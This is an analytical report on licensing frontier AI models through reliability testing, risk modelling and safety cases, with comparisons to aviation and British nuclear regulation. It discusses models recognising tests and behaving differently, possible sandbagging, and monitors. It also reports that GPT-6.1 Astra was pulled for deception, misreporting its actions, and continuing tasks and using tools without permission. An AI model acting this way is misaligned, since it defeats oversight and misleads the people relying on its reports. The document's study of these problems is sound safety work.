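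The test does have a practical use as a shared trigger for safeguards, which would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI's policy required a response to GPT-5.5's cyber abilities, and the company added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, although Mythos Preview did better on the same test.

### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered several ways to avoid impossibly long tests and found that none worked at the level of reliability aviation needs.

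One approach was to track how the time between failures grows as engineers remove errors, then extrapolate. The curve may fit the errors found so far, but it cannot establish that the failure rate will keep falling by several more orders of magnitude. Another was to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, they should rarely fail at the same time. But engineers would have to prove that independence, and measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the whole system. There was already evidence against assuming independence. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

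Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a person who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate should believe after it runs for *t* hours without failing. Under one standard way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it survives another *x* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *x*)

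After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50 percent. Someone with stronger initial confidence would calculate a higher chance, but to reach one in a billion they would have to be nearly convinced before testing began, so the claim would rest mainly on that initial belief.

### How aviation and nuclear power manage without such tests

Aircraft makers show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours by calculating its failure rate from those of its parts, which they can test. To show that a flight-control channel fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, engineers need 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, for example from running 100 units for 3,000 hours each. They then combine the channels' failure rates in a fault tree, which spares them billions of hours of testing but relies on an argument that the channels fail independently.

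With physical models, an applicant can extend the evidence to events nobody wants to stage, such as the break of a reactor's largest pipe. Researchers can check the equations for heat and flow in smaller experiments, and the applicant can use them to identify the worst conditions rather than testing conditions at random.

Operating history can then show whether the calculations were reasonable. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the US figure of 1 in 10,000. The comparison is rough because the reactors differ in design and one tsunami caused three of the melts. It is still a check on the models, and AI developers have no similar check for catastrophic harm.

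None of these methods gives a failure rate for complicated software, which is why the FAA relies on development assurance there.

### Why trials of AI models break the assumptions

Developers of frontier models cannot calculate a model's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, and no equations predict which prompt will cause the worst behavior. They must rely mainly on trials, which often do not meet the conditions for the 3/*n* rule.

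The trials may not be independent. Suppose a developer writes 300 scenarios and runs 100 variations of each, for 30,000 trials. If the model nearly always handles variations of one scenario the same way, the trials provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones would. The bound on the failure rate is then closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000.

Attackers also choose their inputs, so a safeguard can fail more often once somebody has studied its weaknesses, which isn't true of a pump. If 1 prompt in 10,000 defeats a safeguard, someone who automatically tries 10,000 different prompts has about a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time.

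Ordinary use changes too, so a sample that represented it in January may no longer do so in June.

AI has one statistical advantage over aviation, because a released model that does a million runs a day completes 30,000 in about 43 minutes. A regulator could allow a small release, count the failures and widen access if there were few. This would work for frequent failures that someone notices and that do limited damage. If monitoring catches only half of these failures, observing none in *n* runs gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. A small release would not work as a test for biological attacks, where the first observed failure would be the disaster. There are also too few past cases of such severe misuse to estimate its base rate, which is how often it happens even without AI.

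### Models that recognize a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the results don't represent real use however many trials the developer runs.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers assembled 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about whether each one looked like a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one could miss much of another's ability to recognize tests.

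Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier ones. Developers have since released stronger models.

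Researchers obtained these scores by asking the models directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would recognize unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they could not check. The records of real use came from public sources and may differ from a company's own traffic. How test-like a record seemed also depended on which model had written it, which accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in one experiment. The study did not measure whether the models act on what they recognize, but it cites experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognizing a test changed the models' safety-related behavior.

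*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's frequent remarks about being tested made the results unreliable.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80 percent of them. Of 30,000 clean trials, only 6,000 are informative, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the model recognizes 99 percent, only 300 trials are informative and the bound is 1 in 100. The developer doesn't know the percentage and can't get it from the scores in *EvalDetectBench*. The tests the model fails to recognize may also be the ones that cover less dangerous actions, because a realistic email is easier to write than a realistic opportunity to seize control of a data center. Testing can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model might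 misbehave in a simulation because nothing there has consequences.

Developers can make tests more realistic by taking real conversations and having the new model write the replies. Li and colleagues found that this removes only some of the clues that it is a test, because traces of the original model remain even after several replies are replaced. They recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognizable the test is. A regulator could require this fairly easily, and could give less weight to a clean score on a test that models easily recognize.

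### Estimating risk from paths to harm

If nobody can measure the failure rate of the whole system, analysts can try to do what nuclear engineers do and break the path to harm into steps. The most detailed attempt so far concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model, the expected yearly damage is

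attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each step, such as breaking into the network and moving through it. The researchers estimated every factor without AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular problems on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

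No data link a benchmark score to the number of ransomware attacks, so the estimates came from experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, points out that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgment where data are missing. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, each expert had to give about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. The experts discussed their differences in a workshop and revised their numbers. A simulation drew values from each expert's ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution for the total risk.

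This took so much work that the team used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional backgrounds and had it answer the same kinds of questions, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The AI systems available in late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages, so at least part of the fall seems to come from the method.

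In the ransomware scenario, where human and simulated experts could be compared directly, their probability estimates differed by 6 percent on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower, and the resulting increases in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons. The humans also disagreed with each other, and one's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

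In models of this kind, small disagreements about the inputs produce large differences in the result. Suppose an attack needs five steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50 to 70 percent. The chance of completing the attack then rises from about 3 percent to 17 percent. If an equally well-informed expert put the new figure at 60 percent per step, the result would be 8 percent. At 80 percent per step it would be 33 percent, about four times as high.

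Anterola and colleagues went further and estimated the harm from a model's release in dollars. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using their own assumptions about how much a model at the level of Mythos Preview would help different attackers, they calculated that public access would add about $68 billion a year. Varying only the starting estimate across its interval changes the result from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The calculation also does not subtract any benefit from defenders' use of AI, and almost three-quarters of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defensive AI may help most.

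They could not produce a total for biological weapons. Established tests mostly cover the information an attacker would need, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the later stages of making and delivering a weapon. They assigned no values to the number of attempts or the harm from each.

### Whether rough numbers help

The argument for publishing such estimates is that an official who approves a model has in effect judged the chance of disaster to be low enough, and a written figure lets others challenge that judgment. Murray and colleagues add that a capability threshold doesn't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk, so nobody can tell whether the safeguard is sufficient. If a risk model has explicit steps, two experts who disagree about the total risk can find that they differ mainly on, say, how many criminals would use the tool. They can then look for evidence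 on that question.

But a number can look more reliable than the guesses behind it. Boeing's estimate for the 787's battery cells used real data and was still badly wrong. The AI estimates rest on less evidence. They also deal poorly with rare, enormous losses, which are the main reason for licensing frontier models. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to account for such losses when they estimate an average. A company that knows the limit in advance could also adjust a few unverifiable assumptions until its estimated total falls below the limit.

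The objection is a good reason not to use a single estimate as the pass mark for a license, but a weaker one for not requiring an estimate at all, because an applicant who leaves it out has made the same assumptions without writing them down. A regulator could ask for ranges and the most important assumptions, then check whether its decision would change within those ranges.

The cyber calculation shows how that might work. Anterola and colleagues use a reference level of $1 billion a year, based loosely on the damage figure in California's law. Their estimate for unrestricted public access exceeds this level across the full range of baseline costs. Their estimate for access limited to vetted customers is below it at the central baseline but may exceed it near the top of the range. To stay below it, the vetting and monitoring would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent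 of what the public would have. Nobody has shown that an existing system does this. A regulator shouldn't license the restricted release based on the central estimate, but could ask the developer to measure how often impostors get through its vetting.

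## Building a safety case for a frontier model

A developer applying for a license would need a safety case because test scores and risk estimates do not by themselves show that a model is safe enough to release. The safety case would explain why the scores and estimates support that conclusion.

Much of the current thinking about safety cases for AI goes back to two papers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into types, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case should contain.

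### The parts of a case and how to draw them

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account could use. The table follows their sketch except for the last row, which is an added example.

| Part | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What does the developer have to show? | The chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year |
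| Setting | Which model, users and safeguards does the claim cover? | A model with 1 trillion parameters, open to anyone with an account, and an AI assistant that reports suspected misuse to staff |
| Argument | Why does the evidence support the claim? | The model stays below a set of capability limits, so it could not cause such harm even if it tried |
| Evidence | What did people measure or find? | Capability tests, expert advice on where to set the limits, a report from outside testers |
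| Assumptions | What does the argument take for granted? | Improvements after release stay within an allowance that covers a year of better prompts and supporting software |
| Doubts | What could make a step wrong? | The testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability |

Safety engineers call a recorded doubt a "defeater". The developer should answer each one or admit that it remains open.

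Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case be about outcomes. A company must explain why following its own framework keeps the risk acceptable, not just state that it followed the framework or ran the best available tests. Until the explanation is convincing, the reviewer should treat the model as unsafe. This explanation would be difficult to give in the safety case they sketch, because someone could confirm that the model stays below every capability limit and still not know why the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in 10,000.

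Engineers usually draw the case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, each claim goes in a rectangle called a goal. A parallelogram below it shows how that claim is divided into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence. Other shapes show the context and assumptions a claim depends on. The other common notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence, has only three kinds of box, one for each term in its name. The argument box must give the reason the items beneath it are enough to support the claim above. Either notation helps a reviewer spot a claim with nothing under it, but a diagram can look tidy even when its argument is weak.

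How the author divides a claim affects how much the developer has to prove. Suppose the main claim is that a model cannot carry out a damaging cyberattack. If the author divides it by the stages of an attack, and every stage is necessary, the developer only has to show that the model fails at one stage and that a human attacker can't do that stage instead. If the author divides it by type of attack, the developer has to show that the model fails at every type and that the list of types is complete.

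### The kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues distinguish between arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, arguments that control measures would prevent one, and arguments that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. Typical evidence and defeaters for each appear below.

| Argument | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot cause the harm | Poor results on demanding tests, with good tools and no refusals, and a margin for later improvement | A new prompt or tool that raises the results above the limit, or a sign that the model did badly on purpose |
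| Safeguards would prevent it | Determined attacks on the complete system, records of how fast staff respond, and tests for shared weaknesses | A repeatable way past the safeguards, or theft of the model |
| The model can be trusted not to | Consistent good behavior in tests and real use, including when the model has no sign that anyone is watching | A serious act of deception, or evidence that the model behaved well because it recognized the tests |

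An inability argument is the simplest because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought developers could use it for the models of the time. The argument no longer covers every harm. OpenAI applied biological safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution, and Anthropic now treats its leading models as able to help with known weapons. A developer in this position needs a safeguards argument for some dangers but may still use an inability argument for others.

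An argument from safeguards covers the whole system around the model, so it has to specify who can use the model and which protections are running. It also relies on monitoring. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how well a monitor can spot errors or dangerous conduct from a model's actions and reasoning. Altman and Brockman want the criteria for their first proposed capability threshold to focus on monitorability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A safeguards argument that worked for one model could therefore fail for its successor, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

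The argument that a model is trustworthy matters most for harm the model might cause on its own initiative. It helps less against misuse, because a model that faithfully does what people ask may also do it for a criminal. It is also the hardest argument to support, because the best evidence for it is good behavior, which a deceptive model could imitate.

Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument for much more powerful systems, in which people defer to AI advisers they have reason to believe. This would only replace the question of whether the system is safe with the question of whether the advisers are trustworthy. As far as is publicly known, no developer bases a release decision on this argument today.

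Since those papers, safety engineers have started to examine what AI researchers wrote. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on safety engineering to rethink safety cases about alignment, and work through a case study that includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers have also begun to write safety cases earlier in development. Buhl and colleagues used release as their main example, but a model can now cause harm during training, so OpenAI wants a safety case before training starts.

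### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a public report on its tests and safeguards, uses two levels of chemical and biological capability. CB-1 covers help with existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic therefore needs to rely on safeguards in its argument about existing weapons, but it can still argue that the model cannot help enough with novel ones.

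The following illustrative safety case covers novel weapons and starts from Anthropic's published reasons. Its main claim is that Opus 5.5, as released, does not give decisive help to a team trying to make a novel biological or chemical weapon. Reviewers need a definition of "decisive" that they can apply. Here, help is decisive if a team that lacks a certain kind of expert would fail on its own but could succeed with the model in the expert's place.

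The safety case here is for a general release. Customers can use the model through Anthropic's own platforms and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic applies the same expanded biological safeguards to it as to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 models. Organizations whose biological research is impeded by these safeguards can apply to a verification program. If verified users get broader access, the safety case would have to cover them separately.

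Five smaller claims would have to support the main one.

| Smaller claim | Evidence it rests on | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A team making a novel weapon needs scarce expert judgment | Analysis by specialists of where such projects fail | A route that needs only skills the model already has |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model, cannot supply that judgment | Weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying | Experts who get much better work out of the same model |
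| Opus 5.5 is no better in the ways that matter | Test results that differ only modestly, with several of those weaknesses still present | Improvement in the weakness that mattered most |
| The tests revealed the model's full ability | Skilled testers, good tools, ample computing time and a version that doesn't refuse | Much higher scores with a larger budget, or signs that the model held back |
| Release will not add the missing ability | Tests with the tools that users will have, and an allowance for better ones | A new tool that makes up for the weakness |

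Anthropic's published reasoning mainly concerns the two claims about Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The company reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that had ruled out CB-2 for the earlier model. It concludes that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human expertise.

The safety case would need to specify for reviewers whether each of the "several" weaknesses was enough by itself to rule out CB-2, or whether Anthropic relied on all of them together. If each was enough, one remaining weakness would still rule out CB-2, even if the model had improved on the others. If Anthropic relied on all of them together, a model that has overcome some of them might reach CB-2.

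The comparison also carries over any error in the earlier judgment. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about its CB-2 conclusion in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards. Resemblance to Mythos 5.1 alone therefore can't show that a new model is more clearly below the threshold than Mythos 5.1 was. And if Anthropic later compared another model with Opus 5.5, modest differences could add up, as they can with any baseline that moves with each release.

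Anthropic's own results raise another doubt. The company reports that Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in mathematical and scientific reasoning, and matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. These results don't contradict the claim about weapons, because a model can get better at solving well-defined problems and still give poor advice on an open-ended project. But they are a reason to explain which weaknesses remain and why general improvement did not remove them.

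The main claim is less certain than any of the five claims that support it. If a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If one is false, Opus 5.5 may still be safe, but the argument no longer shows that it is.

For that reason, the developer might want a second, independent argument. The safeguards already in place for known weapons could provide one, since they may also stop requests about novel weapons. Anthropic would have to test this directly, because a safeguard that works on known dangers may miss new ones. If the tests went well, an error about the model's ability would not by itself make the release dangerous.

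### Where a laboratory trial would fit

A randomized trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues measured how well people use a model's advice at a laboratory bench, which written tests cannot show. Among those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet.

In a safety case, this result would support a claim that AI gives untrained people little practical help in the laboratory. It would be unusually good evidence because it measures what people did.

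The trial could not support the claim about Opus 5.5. The models tested were more than a year older, and Anthropic already treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons. The participants were also novices doing established tasks. The concern about novel weapons is that a capable team could use the model in place of a missing specialist, and a trial with novices provides little information about that.

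The trial found no evidence that AI increased the completion rate, but it was also too small to rule out a substantial effect of the older models. The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to about 6 points higher. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the completion rate.

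A regulator could ask for a new trial with a current model. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group. Recruiting and supervising that many people would probably take months, but Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Fable 5.1. It would be more practical to run a large trial occasionally and use faster tests to compare each new model with the one in the trial. The developer would then have to defend that comparison, just as Anthropic has to defend the one between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

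### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published principles for safety cases to be made before frontier reinforcement learning. Its *Research and releases* page describes them as initial guidelines covering technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations.

Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, lists the reviewers as a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident. Their performance reviews would take this into account, giving the people who want the run to go ahead a personal reason to find its problems early.

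A training job should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security. Staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a real violation could last an hour even if everyone met the targets. An automatic pause helps when nobody responds to an alert, but only if the monitoring system issues one.

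Under the guidelines, staff should also write dissents that imagine in advance how the run could go wrong, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. These dissents put doubts into the case before anyone approves it. The Indian Express adds that developers should track whether models recognize tests and set the levels of recognition that would block further progress. They should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to make its reasoning look good, which would make that reasoning poor evidence of what the model intends.

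OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so approval under them would not show that a model is safe for employees or the public to use. By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a new process. It does not appear to have published a completed one, so outsiders cannot judge whether the documents contain a full argument or only a list of precautions. thezvi doubts that even complete compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

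### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in comments quoted by thezvi, that this was because the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to Jain, it was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

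Both findings would defeat an argument that the model can be trusted. Deception could also weaken the argument from safeguards, because staff who investigate an alert may rely partly on the model's account of its actions.

Altman called the decision normal business practice and said the model would not have been good for users. The case shows that a developer will sometimes act on unfavorable evidence. It also gives a regulator a useful comparison, since OpenAI considered a decline from the previous model sufficient reason to stop. The public knows the outcome and a short explanation, but not the test scores or how much decline OpenAI would have accepted. The company hopes to train future models from the same base, and each would need new evidence, because the later training could remove the problem or only make it harder to detect.

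### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the closest thing to a public safety case. Its section on misalignment sets out numbered claims, the arguments for them and their limitations.

Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment causes little expected harm, and that its own list of threats is sufficient. It words some claims more cautiously. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm if a model had severe, undetected misalignment that affected its behavior generally.

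It considers such misalignment very unlikely in the first place, for four reasons: experience with its earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, the particular training these models received, and its alignment assessment. Each reason alone supports at most "unlikely", so the conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on how they combine.

Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor starts with even odds of hidden misalignment and that each ground cuts those odds to a third. Four independent grounds would reduce the odds to 1:81, a probability of about 1 percent. If three of them counted as only one piece of evidence because they shared an assumption, such as that the models did not recognize the tests, the odds would be 1:9 and the probability 10 percent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. A reviewer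 would want to know how many of the four grounds this would weaken.

The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. The review might catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve the assessment.

The misalignment section has most of the parts of a full safety case. It differs from a license application because it covers several models and because Anthropic chose both the claims and the acceptable level of risk. The system card for Opus 5.5 is less complete as an argument. It reports test results and conclusions about one model, and refers to the August report for the overall risk from misalignment.

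Anthropic's policy allows it to redact parts of a Risk Report. Some secrecy is justified because detailed biological tests or descriptions of security measures could help an attacker, but redaction prevents the public from seeing the evidence for some claims. A licensing agency would need the unredacted version, and it could require the developer to mark which claims in the public version depend on redacted material.

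### Common faults

When a company reuses an argument, its claim can easily become broader than the evidence. Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5.5 poses a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment relies on a report from the month before the model's release. Relying on that report may be justified. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model did better than any other the company had tested on its automated behavioral audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and that the company's alignment testing still has limits. In a safety case, the developer would have to state that the new model resembles the earlier ones in the relevant ways, so that a reviewer could challenge that claim.

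The setting may also change after approval. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85 percent because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work, such as virology and toxicology.

The change may well have been sensible, but the percentage alone doesn't show its effect on safety. Suppose the safeguards had blocked 100,000 requests a week, of which 20 were dangerous, and now block 15,000. If Anthropic removed only blocks on harmless requests, the safeguards would still stop all 20 dangerous ones. If blocks on dangerous and harmless requests fell by the same share, the safeguards would stop only 3. Anthropic would have to repeat its tests to find out how many dangerous requests are still blocked. A safety case should therefore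 name the version of each safeguard and list the changes that require a new review. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets such a condition for capability, requiring a new case once improvements use up the allowance.

The standard can change as well. Anthropic's August report lists a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing the company's conclusions from before and after the revision has to check whether they were based on the same threshold.

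Missing counter-evidence is harder to notice, because an argument can look complete without it. Opus 5.5 did very well on the behavioral audit. But according to Anthropic's system card, when the model was tested as an agent without the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in real use, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things under different conditions, and Anthropic published both. A safety case that cited only the audit would mislead readers about how much depends on the safeguards.

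Boeing's estimate for the 787's batteries had a similar weakness, because it did not account for the two incidents during the battery's development. A regulator could reduce the risk of such omissions by requiring an AI developer to register its main tests in advance and list every relevant test it ran, including those it abandoned.

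## Reviewing a safety case when there is no code to check it against

Britain has licensed its nuclear sites for about 60 years on the basis of safety arguments that the operators write themselves. This system is the closest precedent for judging a frontier model by its safety case, but it also relies on written standards.

### How British inspectors judge an operator's argument

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Britain and attaches 36 standard conditions to every license, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). One condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Another requires regular reviews of that case, and ONR expects them at least every ten years.

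The operator's main legal duty is to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It doesn't have to satisfy a binding list like the General Design Criteria. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* reduces this duty to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it? The operator may stop only when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant.

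Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. Over 40 years it would prevent 100 × 0.000009 × 40 = 0.036 deaths on average. If the operator values each prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £72,000. The operator would find it hard to justify refusing a £100,000 valve, because it costs only slightly more than the benefit. At £5 million, about 70 times the benefit, the operator could reasonably argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate. ONR treats such calculations as support for a mainly qualitative argument.

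Inspectors judge the safety case against ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which are guidance for inspectors and in most cases not legal requirements. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft for consultation, gives two numerical levels for the total frequency of accidents at one facility that could expose someone off the site to radiation.

| Dose to a person off the site | Unacceptable if more frequent than | Inspectors stop seeking improvements below |
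|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 millisievert | Once a year | Once in 100 years |
| 1–10 millisieverts | Once in 10 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 10–100 millisieverts | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 100–1,000 millisieverts | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| Over 1,000 millisieverts | Once in 10,000 years | Once in a million years |

For comparison, the American limit of 25 rem is 250 millisieverts. A separate pair of levels, once in 100,000 years and once in 10 million years, applies to accidents that kill 100 or more people.

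Earlier editions called these numbers targets. The draft calls them "risk indicators" because ONR (2026) wants inspectors to use the lower level to decide where to spend their time, and does not want operators to treat it as a goal. An operator whose risk is above the upper level can sometimes keep operating for a while if it shows that no reasonable improvement is available in the short term. ONR planned to publish the final version in December 2026.

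Inspectors choose which principles apply to a given plant and examine a sample of the safety case, paying more attention to high or poorly understood risks. They may not insist on a particular notation. ONR's guide *Safety cases* (2026) tells them to check whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety. It also says the operator should identify weaknesses in the design or the safety case, and state any time limits or assumptions on which the case's validity depends.

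### The standards behind the argument

British operators can often point to "relevant good practice", meaning controls that normally reduce the risk enough in similar circumstances, so most of their safety cases do not argue everything from first principles. ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved come first, followed by regulators' published guidance, then standards from other bodies, and finally unwritten industry practice.

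Relevant good practice has no legal force of its own. An operator may take a different approach, but ONR may ask it to show that the result is equivalent and does not usually accept less protection. According to the British government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, the approach in most cases is to apply established good practice and standards.

Britain has therefore moved much of its design code out of the law and into the guidance that inspectors use. That makes it easier to depart from a standard, but inspectors can still compare the alternative with the standard. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020), the edition the draft would replace, is 225 pages long, and more detailed technical guides support it.

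For novel designs, ONR treats relevant good practice as only a starting point and expects a more detailed demonstration. A frontier model would nearly always count as novel. Its regulator could adopt the British form of argument immediately, but would lack most of the material that British inspectors use to test such arguments.

The British system also has trouble keeping safety cases useful. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the energy minister accepted a review's finding that the country's nuclear regulation was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious" (Shanks, 2026). In June, ONR replaced two of its guides with a simpler one. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim is for the people who run the plants to use safety cases in practice again, after operators had been writing them largely to satisfy the regulatory process.

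### The loss of a Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, concluded in October 2009 that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. Design changes made decades earlier had created the danger.

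The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005 to find hazards of this kind. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The defense company QinetiQ, which was supposed to act as independent adviser, supported the approval without reading the reports. The project team then signed off the reports.

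A reviewer with no expertise in fuel systems could have stopped this safety case just by counting the open hazards. The failure also shows that an independent reviewer contributes little if nobody checks that the review took place.

Haddon-Cave recommended a new, independent regulator for military airworthiness, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. He also wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written by the organization that operates the equipment instead of contractors. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from starting with the conclusion that the system was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered and rejected risk cases. The criticism also reached other regulators, and ONR's new guide includes an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case.

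### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that even a well-prepared safety case invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away the rest. She would instead have them look for ways the system could cause harm.

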